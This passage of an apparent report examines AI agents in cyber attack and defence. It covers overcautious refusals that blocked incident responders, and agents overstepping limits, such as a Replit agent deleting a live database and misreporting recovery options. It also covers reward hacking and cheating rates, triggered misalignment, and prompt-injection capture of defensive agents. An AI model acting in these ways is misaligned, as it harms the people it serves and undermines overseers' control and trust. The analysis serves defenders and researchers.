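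*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, and Wang and colleagues had estimated that about 200 examples were enough. In this paper's experiments, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared after accounting for differences in answer length.

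#### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

A model can also pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in situations that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They asked the usual questions once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

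| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models that had learned from insecure code could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a cue related to code.

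These results weaken one of the reassuring comparisons in the original study. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching did become misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts. The same could be true of models trained only to stop refusing, and ordinary questions would not reveal it. Attackers would also use such models for the work they had trained them on, so any cues in the training data would nearly always be present.

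Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a mere loss of refusals and lists three possible explanations: training strengthens a malicious character the model can already imitate, the model learns the intent its training examples imply, or the effect comes from the training process itself.

The evidence for a malicious character is fairly direct. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that training on bad advice had strengthened. One was linked to toxic characters in text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. These results show that the component influences the behaviour, but they do not explain why training on bad car maintenance advice strengthens it.

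Almost all of this research measures how models answer questions in writing, rather than what agents do during a break-in. The result closest to that setting, also from Wang and colleagues, concerns models that had learned to reward hack on real coding tasks. Those models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. An attacker's agent with the same tendencies would be most likely to deceive the attacker, who oversees it.

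For now, removing a model's refusals will most likely produce a model that obeys but behaves unreliably. If the attacker also trains it heavily on deceptive work, it could plausibly act against its own operator, but nobody has yet shown this happening in an actual attack.

### Will attackers use groups of agents?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It forecasts that criminals and other attackers will deliberately build such groups, with agents more sophisticated than its own were in July. The company describes this as "a credible near-term threat for enterprise organizations". It advises defenders to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

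The forecast's general direction is plausible. OpenAI's agents had to improvise their message board, but they still developed a protocol for sending direct messages and settling conflicts between their actions. An attacker could simply give its agents a board. Cooperation also suits this kind of work, because a password that one agent finds is immediately useful to all the others. ReliaQuest had already found criminals selling kits that automate an attack from beginning to end, though Antipov does not say whether any of these kits use several agents.

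How soon it will happen is much less certain. OpenAI locked away the files of the research model behind most of the attack and had stopped running it by July 25. Attackers cannot download that model, so they would need to wait for an open-weight model with similar skill. They would also have to pay for computing, although they might manage with far fewer agents than OpenAI launched.

OpenAI gives no date or probability, and its wording shifts from saying attackers "may" adopt such groups to saying they "will" refine them. The forecast rests mainly on one unplanned incident. OpenAI also has some interest in presenting its own failure as a sign of a change that affects everyone, and it recommends wider use of AI for defence, which it sells. The forecast may still be right, but "near-term" is a judgement based on little evidence.

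Attackers would also find it harder to control their models when the models work in groups. OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another and were conspicuous enough that Hugging Face noticed them while they were still at work. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed would have to prevent both problems with agents that have no restraint of their own. Groups would be easiest to use for operators who do not mind whom they hit or how much attention they attract, which would put bystanders at risk.

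## How can a defender's own AI agent cause harm?

A defender's own agent can misjudge evidence, follow a badly worded instruction too literally, knowingly exceed its limits, or obey an outsider. Any of these faults can do serious damage because an agent that protects a network needs much of the access an intruder would want.

Defenders accept this risk partly because attackers have become faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a November 30, 2026 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about ready-made kits for attacking with AI agents. According to CISA, attackers who use these kits rely on familiar methods and weaknesses but work faster, try more routes and target more organisations. A defender who takes an hour to approve each response may not keep up.

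### The jobs and the access they need

| Job | Access the agent needs | What a small fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Reading logs across the organisation and closing alerts | Hide a real break-in |
| Isolating machines | Cutting machines off from the network | Stop staff or customers from working |
| Patching | Changing system files and restarting machines | Crash many machines at once |
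| Attacking one's own systems to test them | Tools for breaking in, and often passwords | Damage a live service or reach another company's systems |

These agents can be very useful. In July 2026, AI-based alert sorting exposed the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company's analysis agents then reconstructed the attack in hours, which the company says would usually take days.

An agent that sorts alerts can cause harm even though it mostly reads. If it wrongly closes an alert, everyone who relies on the list stops looking into it. The other jobs in the table can cause harm more directly, and on many machines at once. Security software could do this long before AI agents existed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike could have tested that update on a few machines first, but an agent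 writes new commands as it works, so nobody can test them all in advance.

An agent's mistakes can also be hard to notice, because the agent works through an account that other systems trust. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to a company's payments and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can use the agent's access to approve payments, and the records look normal because the approvals came from the trusted agent.

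### Four kinds of fault

An honest error is a mistake in judging the evidence, such as taking a routine backup for data theft.

When a badly stated goal leaves out something the person wanted, the agent pursues only the goal as written. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart.

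In knowing overreach, the agent recognises a limit and crosses it anyway, as some of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Capture means that the agent acts for somebody who has no authority over it. An outsider can capture an agent through prompt injection, but capture can also start inside an organisation. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious employee asks a patching agent to install an update on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority to order the clean-up, but the agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes logs that investigators may need.

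These faults need different remedies. Honest errors call for better evidence, badly stated goals for clearer instructions, overreach for better training, and capture for checks on who gave an instruction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), makes part of this distinction when it defines a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits, unless the operator or an attacker directed them. A company that tracked only control incidents would therefore miss captured agents, even if they did just as much damage.

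### Invented example: bringing open alerts to zero

Suppose a hospital's security manager tells an agent to bring the number of open alerts from 240 to zero by eight in the morning. The agent can close alerts, change the rules that generate them and disconnect machines.

The agent could investigate every alert and fix the cause. It could also suppress the alerts by marking them all as false alarms or making the rules less sensitive. Or it could disconnect the machines that keep raising alerts, which might leave a hospital ward without its patient records. The alert count reaches zero in each case, so the manager cannot tell from the count what the agent did.

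If the manager set no other limits and the agent suppressed the alerts, the main fault is a badly stated goal. If the instructions prohibited changes to the rules and the agent noted the prohibition before changing them, the change is knowing overreach. An agent that investigates properly but mistakes a real intrusion for a false alarm has made an honest error. If an intruder planted an instruction in a log to ignore certain alerts, and the agent followed it, the intruder has captured the agent.

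Real cases will often involve more than one of these faults. The manager should have written a better instruction, but an agent capable of running a hospital's defences should also realise that nobody wants a ward to lose its records overnight.

The manager could ask a person to check a random sample of the closed alerts. If the agent had improperly closed 24 of the 240, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 89% of the time. This check works only if the person can recognise an improper closure, and it won't reveal an alert that never appeared because the agent had changed the rule.

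Experiments suggest that agents often exploit goals like this one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work.

Cheating also spread between agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

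Alert-sorting agents often need to share a case history so that they can learn how others handled similar alerts. If one agent suppresses an alert and records how it did so, others may copy the method even after a supervisor marks it as wrong. Vaid's agents were not doing security work, but the results suggest that supervisors should both reject a bad example and remove it from the shared record.

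### Invented example: isolating 1,000 healthy machines

Suppose a company has 100,000 machines, and intruders have compromised 10 of them. An agent examines every machine and isolates any that it judges to be compromised. It detects 99% of compromised machines and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. On average, this is the result:

| | Total | Isolated | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
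| Healthy machines | 99,990 | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |

The agent isolates about 1,010 machines, and about 1,000 of them are healthy. The share of isolated machines that are actually compromised is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%.

The agent isolates many more healthy machines than compromised ones, even though both of its error rates look low, because healthy machines are so much more common. For half of its isolations to be correct, it could raise a false alarm on only about one healthy machine in 10,000.

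A second check can reduce the number of healthy machines isolated from about 1,000 to 10 if it has the same error rates as the first, its mistakes are independent, and the agent isolates only machines that fail both checks. However, the chance of missing at least one of the 10 compromised machines rises from about 10% to 18%. Fewer healthy machines are spared if both checks read the same misleading log.

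A much larger share of the same agent's isolations would be correct during a large outbreak. With 5,000 compromised machines, it would isolate 4,950 of them and 950 healthy ones, so about 84% of its isolations would be correct. A company might therefore let an agent isolate machines on its own only after staff have confirmed a widespread attack.

This is a failure of reliability, not alignment. The agent isolated machines that appeared compromised, as the company wanted, and it stayed within its authority and hid nothing. A perfectly aligned agent with the same detector would isolate the same machines. A better detector, a second check or a different threshold would help, but training the agent to respect limits would not.

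(Definitions of alignment often include the word "reliably", so someone could call this a failure of alignment too. But that would make every imperfect smoke alarm misaligned.)

The story would involve an alignment problem if the company had told the agent to stop after 50 isolations and it continued, or if the agent had noticed that most of the machines were healthy and left this out of its report. Better detection alone would not fix either problem.

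### What agents have done in practice

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and deceived someone to some degree.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users on sites such as GitHub. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% involve unauthorised access. Most describe little or no lasting damage, but 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. An AI model labelled the complaints and nobody has verified them. People seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. It sorts incidents by type of misbehaviour rather than by the agent's job, so it gives no separate rate for defensive agents.

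In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent, which had administrative access, had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. A patching agent with the same faults could destroy a system and discourage its owner from repairing it.

Organisations have good reason not to publish failures of their own defences, because the details could help an attacker. Public reports therefore probably understate the problem.

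#### How often agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a more controlled comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted how often each one cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

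| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario that closely resembles administrative work, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

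Small differences in the table mean little because the estimates are uncertain. For Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large for this uncertainty to explain, so a defender's choice of model clearly matters. Even at a low cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent that sorted 1,000 alerts a day would cheat on about eight of them. Gray Swan did not test alert sorting, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

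A model that does well in one kind of test may not do well in another. Opus 5 almost never attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated scenarios, but it cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's more ordinary ones. Google's newest models cheated more than the leading models but were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

Some defenders prefer open-weight models so that they can keep sensitive logs on their own machines. The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as their developers. Defenders who keep their data in-house may therefore need to supervise their agents more closely.

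#### Obstacles that agents leave out

OpenAI's own tests also suggest that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, keeps to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

AISI's hacking scenarios gave the opposite result, with Astra attacking outsiders far more often than Sol. The results may differ because Codex tasks are mostly programming rather than hacking. Patching is probably more like the Codex tasks, while testing one's own defences is probably more like AISI's scenarios.

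OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Leaving a failure out of a report can be dangerous in security work. Suppose an agent has to patch 400 servers but cannot log in to 12 of them. If it reports only that it has installed the patch, the owner will assume that all 400 are safe and may stop watching for attacks on that flaw. The agent has damaged nothing and stayed within its limits, but the owner would have been better off with no report.

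OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. A defender who runs the models through other software would have to write similar instructions. The defender could also compare the agent's report with an independent scan of the servers.

### Should defenders attack their own systems continuously?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advised organisations to have their own agents continuously test their production systems by attacking them. The agents would try to break security rules that should always hold, such as a rule that no test machine can reach the payroll database.

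The case for this is that production systems change all the time. Two harmless-looking changes, made weeks apart, can together open an unintended route for attackers. Occasional human testing may miss it for months, while an attacker's agents may find it quickly.

An agent that attacks a well-defended system may have no way to succeed. OpenAI linked its agents' behaviour in July to impossible tasks and long runs. Continuous testing could recreate both conditions, and the problem would get worse as the defences improved.

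Tests of earlier models give some idea of the risk. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its scope or broke an explicit rule in 12.6% of 475 runs of AISI's cyber tests, and Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. At Sol's rate, an agent that ran once a night would break its limits about 46 times a year. Most of these violations might be harmless shortcuts, and OpenAI's production prompt and software would probably make them much rarer. But on a live network, a single violation could take down a service or reach a supplier's systems.

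OpenAI has not fully adopted the practice itself. Its report describes initial assessments by its existing testing teams and ongoing work to make those assessments more autonomous and continuous.

The advice is reasonable if the owner can contain the agent. A defender could start by testing a copy of the production network. This protects customers, but the copy may lack the accidental change that opened a route in the real network. On the live network, firewalls should block the agent from everything outside its scope, so that protection doesn't depend only on the agent's restraint. Each run should have a time limit. The agent also needs to be able to report that the defences held, and this should count as success, since Anthropic's internal research model reliably gave up once its instructions allowed it to stop without penalty.

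### What limits on agents cost in speed

The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. TechInformed describes the limit on tasks less strictly, as advice to start with such tasks before giving agents more autonomy. Taken literally, the agencies' limit would rule out most of the defensive jobs in this section, such as cutting off a hospital's machines, which is both risky and sensitive.

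CISA helped write that guidance in May. In December it urged organisations to contain attacks faster and to arrange authorisation in advance, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). The two positions are compatible if people decide before an attack what an agent may do on its own, though every limit they set will slow some responses.

Restricting a defender's agent to a list of machines does little to hinder it until an intruder moves to a machine that isn't on the list. The intruder can then continue the attack while the agent has to stop and ask for permission.

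Least access means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. The agencies warn against checking those permissions only when the agent starts, because an attacker could later exploit an approval that should have expired. Checking before each action is safer but adds a delay, and an agent may discover while responding to an attack that it lacks a permission it needs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with its own bounded identity. Separate accounts add almost no delay, and they let investigators see which agent did what.

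*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends sandboxing and human oversight. A defensive agent is difficult to sandbox because it cannot protect systems it cannot reach. Sandboxing suits an agent that examines copies of suspicious files better than one that has to isolate machines.

Human approval is the strictest form of oversight and usually the slowest. In the example with 100,000 machines, one person spending two minutes on each of the 1,010 proposed isolations would need about 34 hours. OpenAI's agents took less than half that time to get from a single Hugging Face server to several clusters. More reviewers would help, but people who reject 99 out of 100 proposals may soon stop reading them carefully.

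In OpenAI's automatic review for Codex, a second model examines only the actions that need elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. This is much faster than asking a person to approve every action, but the reviewing model can miss an attack that resembles permitted work, as Anthropic found when it tested auto mode on its own incidents.

Another approach is to let an agent act alone only when somebody can easily undo what it did. Reconnecting an isolated laptop takes minutes if the agent recorded what it did, whereas restoring an erased one may take days or be impossible. However, reversible measures can be weaker. An isolated machine may still contain the intruder's software, and saving a copy of a server before patching it leaves the flaw open for longer. Reversible actions can also cause permanent harm, such as an emergency call missed while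 a machine was offline.

Advance authorisation can combine these limits. The company with 100,000 machines might let its agent isolate up to 20 laptops an hour without asking, but forbid it to act on servers and require it to alert a person when it reaches the limit. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the agent would reach the limit almost immediately. If it found the suspect laptops in random order, there would be about an 82% chance that all 20 were healthy. The limit would do little to stop the intruder, but only 20 people, instead of about 1,000, would have lost the use of their laptops by the time somebody looked at the detector.

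## Why do safety-trained models refuse to investigate attacks?

Safety-trained models and the filters around them judge a request largely by its content. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and code, so the model or filter sometimes mistakes the investigator for the attacker. Models from 2026 seem to refuse ordinary security questions less often than models from 2024 did, but providers' filters still block some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July.

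### The blocked analysis at Hugging Face

After the break-in, Hugging Face's responders had a log of more than 17,000 actions, too many to read by hand in the time they had. They wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident-response analysis.

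The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they used a compressed copy of the model to decode the disguised traffic, unpack the malicious code and build an interface for browsing the record. The decoding mattered because a simple search of the logs had recovered only a quarter of the secrets hidden in them. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials off other companies' servers, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had done the work.

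Hugging Face did not name the hosted models in its first disclosure, on July 16, but did name them in its technical timeline of July 27. Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes the timeline's statement that they "refused a large part of that work". noze also names the two models and adds that their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit as equivalent to launching one. Both articles rely on Hugging Face's account.

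SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that guardrails caused trouble on both sides of the incident, since OpenAI had loosened them for the attacking models and they then hindered the clean-up. The two sides are less alike than this suggests, because OpenAI chose to weaken its own safeguards for a test, while the safeguards that stopped the responders belonged to a different company and were running as they would for any customer. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its feedback to the providers.

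### The investigator's material is the attacker's material

When an incident responder pastes 200 lines of an intruder's script into a model and asks what the script would have done next, nearly all of the text was written by an attacker. The model and the cyber classifier both react to how closely the text resembles a harmful request. The responder's one sentence of explanation has little effect, since anyone could have written it.

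Very superficial cues can determine whether a model refuses. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) built deliberately vulnerable practice pages and gave them the web addresses of real sites in areas such as healthcare and government. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to test any of these harmless pages. In a harder set of tasks, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused these tasks, and six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Only 18 of 800 runs showed the behavior the researchers wanted, in which an agent found out what its target really was and then declined to attack it.

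These were requests to attack something, so they don't measure how often a model refuses to help an investigator. But the results show that a model can wrongly refuse or wrongly comply when it relies on an address instead of examining the target.

The opening words of a request can have a similar effect. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on two requests for exactly the same actions, including collecting credentials from a company's cloud storage and clearing the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

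### One thousand identical requests

Reading requests carefully cannot fully solve the problem, because defenders and attackers can send the same request. In a hypothetical case, a provider receives 1,000 identical requests asking what a piece of malicious code does, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers.

Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers send requests with the same content. A rule based on content alone has to treat all 1,000 requests the same way, so it either helps all 50 attackers or refuses all 950 defenders. Answering half the requests at random doesn't help either, because the provider would serve about 475 defenders and 25 attackers, which is still a ratio of 19 to 1.

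Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Let *b* be the average benefit of answering a defender and *h* the average harm of answering an attacker. Answering does more good than harm if

950 × *b* > 50 × *h*, that is, if *h* < 19 × *b*.

So a provider may be right to refuse even if it knows most of its users are honest, provided one attacker can do more than 19 times as much harm with the answer as one defender can prevent. Such a ratio seems unlikely for an explanation of a common piece of malware, but it is easy to believe for a working attack on an unfixed flaw.

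Attackers can often get their answer elsewhere. If 40 of the 50 attackers could get it from an open-weight model, a refusal stops only 10 of them, and answering is better unless the harm is more than 95 times the benefit. But defenders can use open-weight models too. If the same share of defenders (760 of the 950) have that option, a refusal leaves only 190 of them without an answer, and the break-even figure returns to 19. The figure therefore depends on which group can switch more easily. Hugging Face could switch during an incident because running AI models is its business, but a small hospital could not. ReliaQuest's report suggests that many criminals have already switched.

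A provider might try to break the tie by asking users to state their purpose. Attackers have every reason to claim that they are authorised, while many defenders won't bother. If all 50 attackers make the claim and 570 of the defenders do, attackers make up about 8% of those who claim authorisation and none of those who don't. The claim has become a small piece of evidence against the person making it. (This would stop working as soon as attackers noticed and dropped the claim.)

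The example leaves out partial answers. A model can explain in general terms what the code does and how to remove it without explaining how to use it. Such an answer is more useful to most defenders than to most attackers, but responders during an incident often need the details it omits.

### Refusals in a student competition

The most direct measurement of the problem is the March 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They analysed 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against attacks by professionals. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, deflected the question or gave only vague guidance.

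The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. The rates varied much more by task and wording than by model.

| Kind of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (making its settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
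| Analysing logs | 0% |
| Contains an attack term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack term | 11.2% |
| States authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| States no authorisation | 11.6% |
| Contains an attack term and states authorisation | 50.0% |
| Contains an attack term but states no authorisation | 28.7% |

The zero for log analysis seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, in which providers blocked the analysis of a log. This is probably because the students' questions about logs contained little attack-like language, while Hugging Face's log consisted of attack commands. Refusals seem to depend more on the text included in a request than on what the task is called.

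#### What the wording explains

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. The models refused requests containing any of 11 attack terms 2.72 times as often as requests containing none, but the published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one. Those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so the models refused about 250 requests that contained none of the terms.

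The models in the paper were apparently reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful requests, which a defender can't avoid by rewording the same task. The researchers trained programs to predict from a request whether the models would refuse it. They scored each program by how often it rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to be close in meaning to each other. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests closest to a refused one were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

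#### Why stating authorisation didn't help

The students who said they were authorised did worse than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. The second explanation fits the calculation with 1,000 requests, in which models refuse honest users because others lie.

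Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mostly when asking for something that sounded alarming. The researchers tried to rule this out by removing the claim from requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they rewrote only those, the rate could not have risen, and it could have fallen even if the wording made no difference, because a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time. Resending the same requests unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance. It is therefore more certain that claiming authorisation failed to reduce refusals than that it increased them.

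According to Campbell, models refused slightly less often when the prompt described an incident already under way, but this benefit disappeared when the prompt also included attack terms or a claim of authorisation.

#### How accurate the counts are

The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help". To check this method, three of them labelled 200 answers by hand. The search counted 50% of these answers as refusals, while the three researchers, by majority vote, counted 35%, so they treat their reported refusal rates as upper bounds.

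That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The paper calls the 200 answers a random sample, but a representative sample would have contained about 24 detected refusals, not 100. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 detected refusals were false alarms and that the method missed 5 real refusals among the other 100 answers. If those error rates held for all 2,390 requests, the false alarms and missed refusals would nearly cancel out, and the overall refusal rate would still be close to 12%. The rates for single tasks are less reliable, because the errors may not cancel within each task.

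### Do newer models still refuse?

All three models in the competition study date from 2024, which is old for this field. The closest thing to an update is a September 2026 test in *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which used 150 real questions from a public security forum. Three experts sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk, and the models answered nearly all the benign ones in full.

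Each model received 50 ambiguous questions, which are more informative than the others because many of a responder's requests would also be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also separated refusals by the model from blocks by the provider, which the competition study had not done.

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Model refused | Provider blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
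| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 |

The models gave a full answer 75.3% of the time and refused outright only nine times in 400, with one model responsible for eight of those refusals. Provider blocks were more common than refusals, and most affected a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions differ from the students' requests, so comparing the two studies can't show exactly how large the improvement is, but newer models do seem to flatly refuse defenders less often than older ones did.

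An investigation usually involves more than one question, however, and the newer models' answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Inserting two invented refusals before the same ambiguous question reduced full answers from 75.3% to 57.8%, while inserting invented acceptances raised them to 81.0%. One mistaken refusal early in a long investigation could therefore lead to more of them. In a separate test, a conversation that worked through a task step by step reduced full answers from 74.2% to 57.2% across all risk levels. For Claude Opus 4.6, they fell from 72 of 75 to 37, although two of the GPT-5.6 models became more helpful. Even among benign questions, full answers fell from 199 of 200 to 180.

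#### Blocks during longer tasks

Agents that do security work over many steps run into filters more often. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find flaws in mobile software, recorded blocks by the provider in 25.0% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of runs with the newer Claude Opus 5. It recorded none with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.2. A block was usually the last event in a run, though agents sometimes continued. In one in six blocked runs, the agent still demonstrated a flaw.

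This seems to reverse the pattern between the two providers on the forum questions. The filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol on a fifth of the ambiguous questions but in none of the MobileCybench runs, while the Claude models went from no blocks to many. The Claude versions were different, and so was the software connecting each model to its tools. Neither test is enough to conclude that one provider is generally stricter.

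*Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes how the developers of OpenWorker, an open-source project, asked for a security review of their own code. Both Claude Code running Fable 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol refused, though Codex first did a decent job of mapping possible lines of attack. The article says that refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code has no apparent security benefit.

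There is a reason to refuse, though it may not outweigh the drawbacks. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request, and the provider would see no difference.

Finding flaws is closer to attacking than investigating is, and neither of these cases involved a break-in. Hugging Face's experience is still the main evidence of how 2026 models respond when asked to investigate a real attack. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the high scores on forum questions, because a forum question is a paragraph or two written for the public, while Hugging Face was submitting live attack code in bulk.

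### Failure, prudence or a faulty filter?

Campbell and colleagues regard these refusals as a failure of alignment. Developers want to stop attackers, but presumably none of them meant to stop Hugging Face from investigating what had happened to its own servers. On this view, a model that refuses to help a responder isn't acting as intended, and erring towards refusal doesn't excuse the mistake. Campbell argues that developers have overlooked the problem because most safety tests count every refusal as a success.

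The inconsistency of the refusals supports this view more than their number does. Yang and colleagues found that, on 20 ambiguous questions, models gave 67 full answers out of 160 when the conversation contained earlier refusals, and 108 when it contained an invented, unrelated exchange in which the assistant had helped reset a password. The user and the risk were the same in both cases, so a model weighing the likely purpose of a request should have answered about as often in each.

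But an imperfect judgement isn't always a misaligned one. A defender's agent that isolates healthy machines because its detector is unreliable has an accuracy problem, and a model that can't tell a responder from an attacker may have the same problem. It becomes an alignment problem when the model has good evidence of a legitimate purpose and its training has taught it to disregard that evidence. The 2024 models look guilty of this, at least to some extent, since they knew from the conversation that many of the students were defending a network and refused them anyway. (A sceptic could reply that those were only claims.)

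#### The case for refusing

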